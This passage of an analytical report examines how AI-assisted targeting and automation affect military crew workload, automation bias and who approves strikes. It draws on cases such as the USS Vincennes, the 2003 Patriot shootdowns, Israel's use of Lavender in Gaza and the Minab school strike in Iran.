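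The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm grew by two drones, shrank by two or stayed the same size. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. For a given swarm size, participants tended to report a higher workload when the swarm had just shrunk than when its size had not changed, as if some of the earlier strain remained. When the swarm had just grown by two, they reported the same workload or less.

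The second study tested 18 participants with up to 24 drones, and the number changed by 4 to 16 at a time. Participants were less accurate after an increase of eight than when the number had stayed constant, and more accurate after a decrease of eight. The differences in reported workload had largely disappeared. So a sudden increase could make people perform worse without making them rate the task as harder than usual for that number of drones. If this holds for air-defence crews, software that routes decisions according to how busy operators say they are could fail to detect that one of them has begun to miss things.

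That condition is very uncertain, because the effects were modest, the participants were members of the public, and spotting a missing dot is a test of visual tracking. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems, neither of which the experiment included.

### Watching instead of doing

A soldier who identifies aircraft all day stays in practice and knows what is in the sky. If software identifies the aircraft while the soldier watches, the soldier has less to do and is also doing a different job.

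One limit on supervision is vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The task was easy, so overload doesn't explain the misses. A small crew on a quiet night shift faces the same problem when it watches a system that rarely makes a mistake, and reducing its workload further would not help.

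Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. They cite a review that found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

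Better software can still reduce mistakes overall, even if operators catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a poor system is wrong 100 times in 1,000 and its wary operator catches 90 per cent of the errors, so ten get through. A better system is wrong 10 times in 1,000 and its trusting operator catches only half, so five get through. The better system is safer, but its operator contributes much less to that safety, and an army that still expects the operator to catch nine errors in ten will overestimate the protection the operator provides.

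Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

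In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. Those figures appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

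Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who would have scored about 50 by guessing. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

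The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, close to the total number of easy rounds in which they would have received AI advice. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

Other research also suggests that knowledge of the task helps. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that suited their expertise, and the bias was much weaker in other studies of experts doing realistic tasks. An experienced air-defence crew might therefore do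 better than laboratory results imply. But the cadets' test took about 12 minutes and did not measure errors of omission, which one would expect after hours of watching a reliable machine.

The third difference appears when the machine hands back control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts they could not automate, while removing the practice people need to do those parts well. The person taking over must also rebuild their understanding of the situation before acting. That kind of work caused the OFFSET commander's longest overload. In the British trials on a simulated warship, officers seemed to understand the situation less well in some parts of the mission when the programs were working together for them.

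A common remedy for wandering attention is to make people take part more often. An essay from National Defense University argues that "passive monitoring is insufficient" and calls for fixed points at which a person must intervene or review what the machine is doing. This is plausible, but it takes time. If a compulsory check adds 10 seconds to each 10-second interaction in the drone example, the fan-out drops from 12 to about 6. An army has to divide the gain from automation between giving each operator more machines and giving each operator more time to check them.

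### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an automated combat system that could track many targets at once. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

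The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civil and military aircraft. One of its guns had jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes one team in the command centre working frantically to sink the boats.

About three minutes into the flight, an operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The operator's equipment had briefly picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not sending that signal. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the equipment to query the area around the airfield, and that area did not move with the target unless someone changed it by hand. One officer suggested that the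 contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the identification.

The aircraft kept coming and did not answer radio warnings. When it was 20 miles away, the captain decided not to fire. As it came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending. The data showed it climbing steadily. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console directly ahead, and later said there had been no reason to doubt the people who made the report. The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, had spent most of that time on the gunboats, and had less than a minute for the final decision. The two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

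The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering.

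The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew misread or ignored accurate height data rather than overruling a correct identification.

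A shortage of people did not cause the disaster. The investigation rated the ship's personnel readiness as satisfactory, and several people in the room could have read the altitude from a screen. Extra people add little protection if they all listen to the same person on the same circuit. Three other members of the watch supported the belief that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have done so independently.

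The arrangement of the crew did matter. For operations in the Gulf, the captain had moved the best air-defence officer to the neighbouring seat, and a much less experienced officer had taken over the old post. Crist concluded that this had removed a double check on reports from the consoles. Fewer people were able to catch a mistake, even though the same number of seats were filled.

Supporters of smaller crews can fairly argue that software might have prevented part of this. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended looking at a way to display whether a contact was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. With a direct display, the captain would not have had to rely on a chain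 of spoken reports, but would still have had to deal with the gunboats and decide in the same amount of time.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. These cases are closer to current plans for smaller crews, because the first error was the machine's. The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, shot down on 23 March 2003 while returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

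A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, established that the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that a radar-homing missile was coming straight at them. They queried the track electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

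The board found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a limited picture of the air traffic around them. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

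On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system had run largely automatically and operators had been trained to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system.

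Supervision by these crews failed on single tracks, in a normally staffed control station, rather than under the flood of tracks that critics of small crews usually describe. A workload low enough to avoid task saturation is therefore not enough to make supervision reliable. A fourth soldier looking at the same wrong symbol might have changed nothing, but a working link to a headquarters with better information could have done more.

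John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews for years after the shootdowns and concluded that the Army had automated the system without thinking hard enough about what was left for people to do, and had then trained them mainly in routine drills. Supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a simple one, because the supervisor must know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Hawley argued that a supervised weapon is in practice fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained.

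Hawley's conclusion is compatible with smaller crews, but only if their members are experts. Two people who understood the system's weaknesses might well supervise it better than five soldiers who had learned a drill. They would need years of experience and realistic practice with false tracks, which is expensive, and an army that moves people to new posts every few years would keep losing them. An army that cut both the crew and its training because it believed the software now did the work would repeat the mistake Hawley described.

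### Approving strikes

The robot experiments are a poor guide to the workload of a commander who approves strikes. The commander can't undo a strike, whereas a person who sends a drone to the wrong building can usually call it back. The commander may also have to weigh the chance of civilian deaths, the source of the intelligence and the position of friendly troops, none of which appeared in the experiments on drone swarms.

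The fan-out formula also fits this work badly, because an incoming missile, unlike a drone that has finished its task, cannot wait until the operator is free. The number of tracks one approver can handle is therefore the time available divided by the time a proper examination takes. If an examination takes 25 seconds and the crew has two minutes, one approver can handle four tracks. Making the interceptors more autonomous would not change that number, although software that gathered the evidence faster might.

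Little public evidence shows how long a proper examination takes or how quickly judgement deteriorates as approvals accumulate. Naval exercises yield too little data to fill the gap, so Iversen and DiVita were building a simulation. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing officers in mid-career or later, who are more likely than cadets to hold this kind of authority, and suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams. They also note that the fault may lie above the approving officer. If standing procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, an officer can follow a wrong recommendation without showing any bias.

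Reports from recent wars mostly concern speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg account of the US war against Iran, in which Maven brought information to senior commanders for decision within minutes, a process that once took hours or days. This measures how fast work reaches commanders. Even if accurate, the disputed approval times from Gaza would not show how many errors the approvers caught.

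Time per approval would also understate a commander's workload, because approving is seldom a commander's only task. While the airliner was in the air, the captain of the Vincennes was fighting the gunboats, commanding two other warships, keeping track of a helicopter that had come under fire, and preparing to take charge of American combat aircraft on their way to the area.

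## Whether decisions have moved up or down in practice

A commander who has more to supervise than one person can manage may share authority with subordinates, keep it and approve faster, or take over a few cases and neglect the rest. Recent wars offer some evidence of what commanders do. To judge a case, one would want to know who could approve a strike before and after the new software arrived, how long a decision took, and how many people worked on it. Ukraine, Israel, the United States and China have not published all of this, so the evidence comes mostly from leaks, interviews and officials' remarks.

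### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces share information through several programs, including Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a digital map, and GIS Arta, which passes each target to a gun well placed to hit it. The Times reported in 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time from spotting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to one. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of the US Congress that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Her figure probably covers more of the work leading up to a shot than the GIS Arta figure, which covers the last step.

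Much of this speed did not require AI. GIS Arta assigns targets to guns much as a taxi app assigns passengers to drivers, and it can do so without machine learning. Programs that recognise targets in drone video are newer and have been less reliable. In Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an interviewee, Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting captured less than half the targets because the enemy camouflages them. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet left the final strike to a person.

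A strike can be equally fast whether the drone crew or its commander makes the decision, so speed alone does not show who approved it. A crew may attack within a minute because its commander gave it standing permission that morning, which is delegation, or because the commander is watching the same video and approves the strike at once, which is close control from above.

Decisions seem to have moved both up and down. Visitors to Ukrainian command posts have described battalion and brigade commanders who watch an assault by drone and tell the soldiers by radio which trench to enter next. The generals Singer describes did much the same, and neglected their own work to do it. The Ukrainian commanders often have a better reason, because a drone above a trench can show what is round the next corner, which the soldiers in the trench cannot see.

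In 2025 Bohdan Krotevych, a former chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov brigade, publicly accused the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, of micromanagement. Such complaints are better evidence of commanders' habits than of AI's effects, since some senior Ukrainian officers began their careers in the Soviet army, and a general needs only a video link and a radio to direct a platoon. They are also anecdotes, so they do not establish how often senior officers intervene, or whether they do it more than before the software arrived.

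An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post suggests that AI has moved decisions in two directions in Ukraine and Israel. At headquarters, AI sifts the information and the commander "remains the sole decision-maker". At the front, machines take over small, urgent decisions, such as how to follow a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. The article cites no particular battle or unit, but the distinction is useful. A person keeps their authority when a drone completes an attack they have already ordered, but if the drone picks a different target, the decision has moved down to a machine rather than to a lieutenant.

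### Israel

The best-documented transfer of authority to lower ranks occurred in Israel's war in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli army issued an order on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and military sites that had not been priorities in earlier Gaza wars, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In those wars, officers usually had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians, and they could rarely risk killing ten or more.

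AI helped supply the targets. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's military chief of staff until early 2023, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system it used in the 2021 war produced 100 a day. The directorate that ran this work had hundreds of soldiers.

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published six intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The number depended on the cutoff score the army chose. About two weeks into the war, after a manual check of a sample found the program about 90 per cent accurate, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer recalled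 spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there, and checking only their sex would have removed few of them.

The army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and army directives. In reply to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had acted lawfully.

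The two accounts conflict on what the program did, but less on how officers treated its output. An officer with a long list can spend just 20 seconds on a check even if the army requires an independent examination. The 20-second figure is weak evidence, however, because it is one anonymous officer's recollection and concerns suspected low-ranking militants. Checking a name was also only one step, because someone still had to find the person, choose a weapon and approve the strike. The six officers' accounts would be easier to assess if the army had published records of how long its checks took.

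The order of events suggests that AI did not cause the transfer of authority. The army widened its officers' powers on the first day of the war, about two weeks before it reportedly let them adopt Lavender's lists. In November 2023 it tightened some rules, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. Commanders changed these limits for their own reasons and could have done so without AI.

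But the authority would have mattered less without the software. An officer who may approve strikes on junior militants can rarely use that power if analysts find only 50 targets a year, whereas a list of thousands lets hundreds of officers use it every day. As with the thresholds in the invented raid, though, whoever sets the score at which a person counts as a target has much of the influence.

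### The United States in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, American forces had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Five people familiar with the matter told the Post that both militaries were using Maven. The American total averages about 460 targets a day, or one every three minutes. This is about a fiftieth of the 1,000 decisions an hour that US Army leaders hope to reach.

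Commanders did not have to approve targets at that rate during the strikes, because planners had prepared many of them beforehand. The United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. According to the Israeli army, the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites for this campaign, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the war. The time spent on each approval is therefore unknown. A general could have spent an hour on one target in January and approved a hundred others together on the eve of the war.

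The process also involved many people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the steps, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes thousands more people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for the target lists.

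Maven compressed parts of this sequence. People familiar with its use told the Post that it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version also used Anthropic's Claude. Defense One considers Claude an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use, though public discussion often centres on it. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists.

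Approval for strikes seems to have stayed high in the chain of command. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander (a lieutenant general or vice admiral) usually gives it, and that sensitive targets need approval from someone more senior. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that people would always make the final decisions. He also said that AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, but he was talking about sifting data, not approving strikes.

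Some evidence suggests that authority had moved down before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, the Trump administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of permissible targets. In 2025 the administration also ended a programme to reduce civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. If the lower level applied to Iran, it was formal delegation, but politicians chose it for reasons that had little to do with AI.

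### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics blamed AI almost at once, and the case offers a rare view of how a bad target gets through a large organisation.

The basic facts are fairly well established. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, but a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images later showed three public entrances and a sports field painted on the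 asphalt. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against recent imagery. Investigators had not determined why nobody had done so.

AI's part is much less certain, and accounts of it have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that the mistake was more likely a common human error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who built the target lists. A former official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not been on a list before the planning for this war. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

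In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that relied on officials who knew the Pentagon's findings. The officials described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but the information never reached the main targeting database. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, also reports that staffing cuts contributed. These accounts all draw on one investigation, so their agreement does little to confirm it.

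The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry, which was still unpublished in late October. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If a database lists a school as a naval building, software that uses the database may well recommend the school. The original error is human, but the software passes it on quickly and may make it look more credible. An officer who sees the same label in the database and in Maven's recommendation might mistake one piece of evidence for two.

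Nobody has established whether a slower process would have caught the error. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners, working without Maven, had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". The similarity suggests that neglected records can cause such a strike without AI, though a target list of thousands creates many more opportunities for this kind of error.

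Maven's ability to recognise objects may not have mattered in Minab. The building was where the database listed it, and the mistake was about what people used it for. Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Military Times cites, are old but show that Maven identified objects in images with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, and below 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

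The Post could not find out who had approved the school as a target. A person familiar with the process told the paper that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts who worked inside Central Command. If this account is right, unfiltered options piled up among the people who were supposed to filter them, rather than in front of the commander, as critics of AI-enabled command expect. The commander may then have had no obvious reason to recheck a target that looked thoroughly vetted. More analysts might have helped with that, but giving a second general the authority to approve strikes would not have.

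Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a possible check in which software compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and passes anomalies to a person. This might have worked in Minab, where the school's play area had been visible on Google Earth since at least 2017. Like any referral rule, it would need people with enough time to examine what it flagged.

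### China

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about them consists of what their officers and researchers write. It does not show how the PLA approves strikes, and it includes no approval times or staff numbers to compare.

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party and has a tradition of centralised command. Its dual-command structure, which balances Party control against military efficiency, slows decisions even when commanders agree. The PLA is investing in technology for its headquarters, and in *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) expects it to have advanced and highly resilient command information systems in a future crisis. Such systems can support centralised or decentralised command, so the investment does not show which the PLA prefers.

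In an October 2025 RAND study of Chinese military writings, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues consider whether the PLA could adopt mission command and set out three possible futures. In one, Beijing decides that centralised command cannot work and trusts its officers with more authority. Their decisions become faster and harder to disrupt, which might make China's leaders more willing to use force. In another, the Party's priorities and the army's resistance keep command centralised, and decisions stay slow and inflexible.

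In the third future, delegation is only partial, because leaders want it but distrustful mid-level commanders hold it back. Some units perform well, while others exceed their authority. Delegation can improve an army's performance in war but also make war more likely. This future may be the most dangerous in a crisis, because a local unit could start a clash that nobody in Beijing had ordered.

RAND expects the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. Even after a full change of doctrine, a habit of micromanagement could leave front-line units with autonomy "in name only", so that decisions would be centralised in practice even though the rules delegate them. This is a forecast, however, and outsiders find the PLA hard to assess. In 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Breaking Defense that some Chinese writers imagined AI empowering front-line commanders, and that it was too early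 to know whether China's leaders took these ideas seriously.

Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) explains that a more flexible PLA would also weaken the standard American tactic of attacking command centres, because decentralised forces would better withstand it. Kikuchi, in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, finds that two services with a reputation for excessive centralisation, the US Navy and Air Force, adopted mission command partly because they expected China, and to a lesser degree Russia, to attack their command networks. An enemy's ability to cut communications can therefore push a military to delegate, regardless of how AI affects command.

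### RAND's case for mission command

RAND's January 2026 report covers AI and command in general, and its conclusion is less tentative than those in RAND's work on China. Burdette and six co-authors divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They ask how each would change if AI removed human brainpower as a limit on what an army could do.

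Even under that assumption, RAND thinks mission command will persist because, as ScienceBlog explains, better software does not give a front-line unit and its headquarters each other's information. RAND does not expect one headquarters to direct everything, even if AI could plan a whole war, or headquarters to become largely unnecessary, even if every drone could make its own decisions.

The argument also assumes that the unit and the headquarters cannot send each other everything they know. This is reasonable in a war against a capable enemy, because jamming cuts links and messages arrive late. AI systems that coordinate deception, which RAND calls "fog of war machines", would add to the difficulty, because a distant headquarters would have more trouble detecting the deception than a patrol that could walk up and touch a decoy.

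The assumption is weaker in some of the cases above. A Ukrainian brigade commander with a drone over the trench may know more about the next 50 metres than the soldiers in it. No American unit was near the building in Iran to contribute local knowledge, and the information that would have saved the school was in satellite images and analysts' notes, so mission command would have made little difference. RAND's reasoning is most convincing for dispersed ground forces under jamming and least convincing for planned air strikes on fixed targets.

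RAND advises favouring mission command and gives similar advice on mass, deception and cyber resilience. It acknowledges that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational challenge as a technical one. An army could accept RAND's whole argument and still fail to delegate, as RAND's study of China suggests.

### Cause or habit

The cases differ in how much they reveal, and the columns on authority and on speed have little to do with each other.

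| | Who could approve a strike | Reported change in speed | Number of people | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Unclear; reports of both fast local strikes and close direction from above | 20 minutes to 1 for artillery | No reliable count | Press reports and anecdotes |
| Israel in Gaza | Mid-ranking officers gained authority in October 2023 | About 20 seconds to check a name, with no earlier figure to compare | Hundreds in the target directorate | Anonymous officers, whom the army partly contradicts |
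| United States in Iran | Usually a three-star commander; sources report a general lowering of authorisation levels | Hours or days of data work reduced to seconds | Thousands, counting those who build target lists | Officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry |
| China | Centralised, with a debate about delegation | None reported | None reported | Military writings, not wartime practice |

No case shows that AI alone moved authority up or down. Israel's officers gained authority through an order, and the reported change in the United States was a political decision. Ukrainian commanders who direct small units rely on video and radio, and the Communist Party's wish for control shapes Chinese command far more than software. Doctrine has also changed without AI. War on the Rocks traces the American revival of mission command after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had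 failed to keep up with such complex fighting.

The better explanation is that armies have used AI to do more of what they had already chosen to do. Israel wanted to strike many more people and used software to find them. Maven helped the United States achieve the fast opening it wanted for its campaign. AI still matters, because a policy of striking every junior militant would have been close to impossible with 50 targets a year, and commanders may adopt such policies more readily once they know software can supply the targets. The Israeli army had used AI to find targets in 2021, so its leaders knew roughly what they could ask for on 7 October 2023.

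There is stronger evidence that AI has directly changed the work behind a decision. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that AI-enabled command redistributes thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up the older process, in which staff collected and interpreted information by hand, one stage after another. The reports from Gaza and Minab fit this argument. Much of the choice lay with whoever set Lavender's cut-off score or was responsible for keeping a database entry up to date, and these people may have had no engagement authority. An organisation chart would not show this change, because the same officers could still be signing the same approvals.

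## What smaller crews lose when people or networks fail

The accounts from Gaza and Iran mostly concern command systems that were running normally. A crew also has to survive attack, stay alert for weeks and keep working when someone falls ill or a network link fails.

### Hard to find, easy to break

The first argument for small headquarters is that they are harder for an enemy to detect. Jensen's Defense One article on command structures includes an image of a US brigade's electronic emissions during training in California, with the command posts in bright red. Jensen also cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine as a warning to any headquarters that stays in one place. Fifteen people in three vehicles can hide in a barn and leave a site much sooner than 150 people in tents.

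Headcount is only a rough guide to emissions, however, because they come from equipment such as data links to distant servers. A small staff that queries an AI model by satellite all day could be easier to find than a larger staff whose members talk in person. Running the software on local computers avoids some of that traffic, but the computers need power and someone to repair them. Jensen accepts that staffs with AI agents would need more computing capacity, better cyber defences and stress tests under attack conditions.

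The first objection to small crews is fatigue. Two consoles that must be staffed day and night require 48 hours of work a day, which is eight hours each for a crew of six and twelve each for a crew of four. If one person falls ill, the remaining members of the larger crew work 9.6 hours each, while those of the smaller crew work 16. They might manage that for a night, but not for a month. Making the work at each console easier does not shorten these hours unless the software also reduces the number of consoles that need a person.

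In a small crew, only one soldier may know how to restart the network or read a raw radar picture. If that soldier falls sick, the crew loses that skill as well.

### Which part of a headquarters to shrink

To get the benefits of a small headquarters while limiting these losses, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose in *The Machine Staff* using AI to shrink the part that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it.

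Richards and Arrington start with the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated judgement of its own field. A logistics section's estimate, for example, covers how much fuel the force has and what that fuel allows it to do. Large staffs spend much of their time gathering and reconciling the facts behind these estimates, which software can do continuously. The remaining officers would each need more expertise. Richards and Arrington cite the Air Force's DASH trial in Las Vegas as evidence that software can do such work. They want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for different staff designs.

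The division is sensible but hard to make in practice, because people who produce information also check it. The analysts who noticed that the site in Minab had changed were doing the kind of work that software would do under this proposal. An officer who receives a finished estimate may never see the odd detail that would have troubled the person compiling it.

Richards and Arrington acknowledge that spare people help a headquarters keep working when links are cut or a section chief is lost in a crisis. Their design would keep the coordinators, but if the software failed, the coordinators would also have to produce the information it had supplied. A trial in one headquarters would be a much safer way to test whether they could do this than reorganising every staff at once. The trial would answer the question only if the organisers cut the links and removed key officers partway through.

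### What a spare person is worth

A simple calculation shows why armies keep spare people. Suppose that each person trained for a job is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and that one person's absence has no bearing on another's. The chance that nobody can do the job is then

0.1ⁿ

where n is the number of trained people. With one person it is 0.1, with two it is 0.01, and with three it is 0.001. Cutting from three to one makes a complete gap a hundred times more likely.

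Real absences are often connected. Suppose each person still has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, but 2 of those percentage points come from an event that disables everyone at once, such as a missile hitting their shelter. If that event does not happen, each person is independently unavailable with a probability of 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082. The chance that all n people are unavailable is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ⁿ.

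| Trained people | Chance that none is available, if absences are independent | The same chance with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | About 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | About 2.1% |

A second person still helps a great deal, but a third adds little, and no number of extra people can bring the chance of failure below 2 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but air-defence crews do share many causes of failure. They sit in the same shelter, work the same exhausting shift and look at the same screen. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also all learned to trust the system. Scattering people protects them from a single missile, but makes them rely on links that an enemy may jam all at once. One absence can also cause the next, because the remaining crew have to work longer.

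A larger crew does not always cope better with absences. If ten specialists each hold a post that nobody else can fill, and each is independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, all ten posts are filled only 35 per cent of the time. With three such posts, the figure is 73 per cent. Three soldiers who can all do one another's jobs may therefore be more resilient than ten who cannot. Resilience depends on how many people can do each essential job, and cutting the crew can reduce that number without anyone noticing until someone is missing.

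### The US Navy's long trial

The US Navy has the longest experience of deliberately reducing crews. Much of a crew's work is maintenance and keeping watch, so the Navy's experience is better evidence about fatigue and spare capacity than about decisions to fire.

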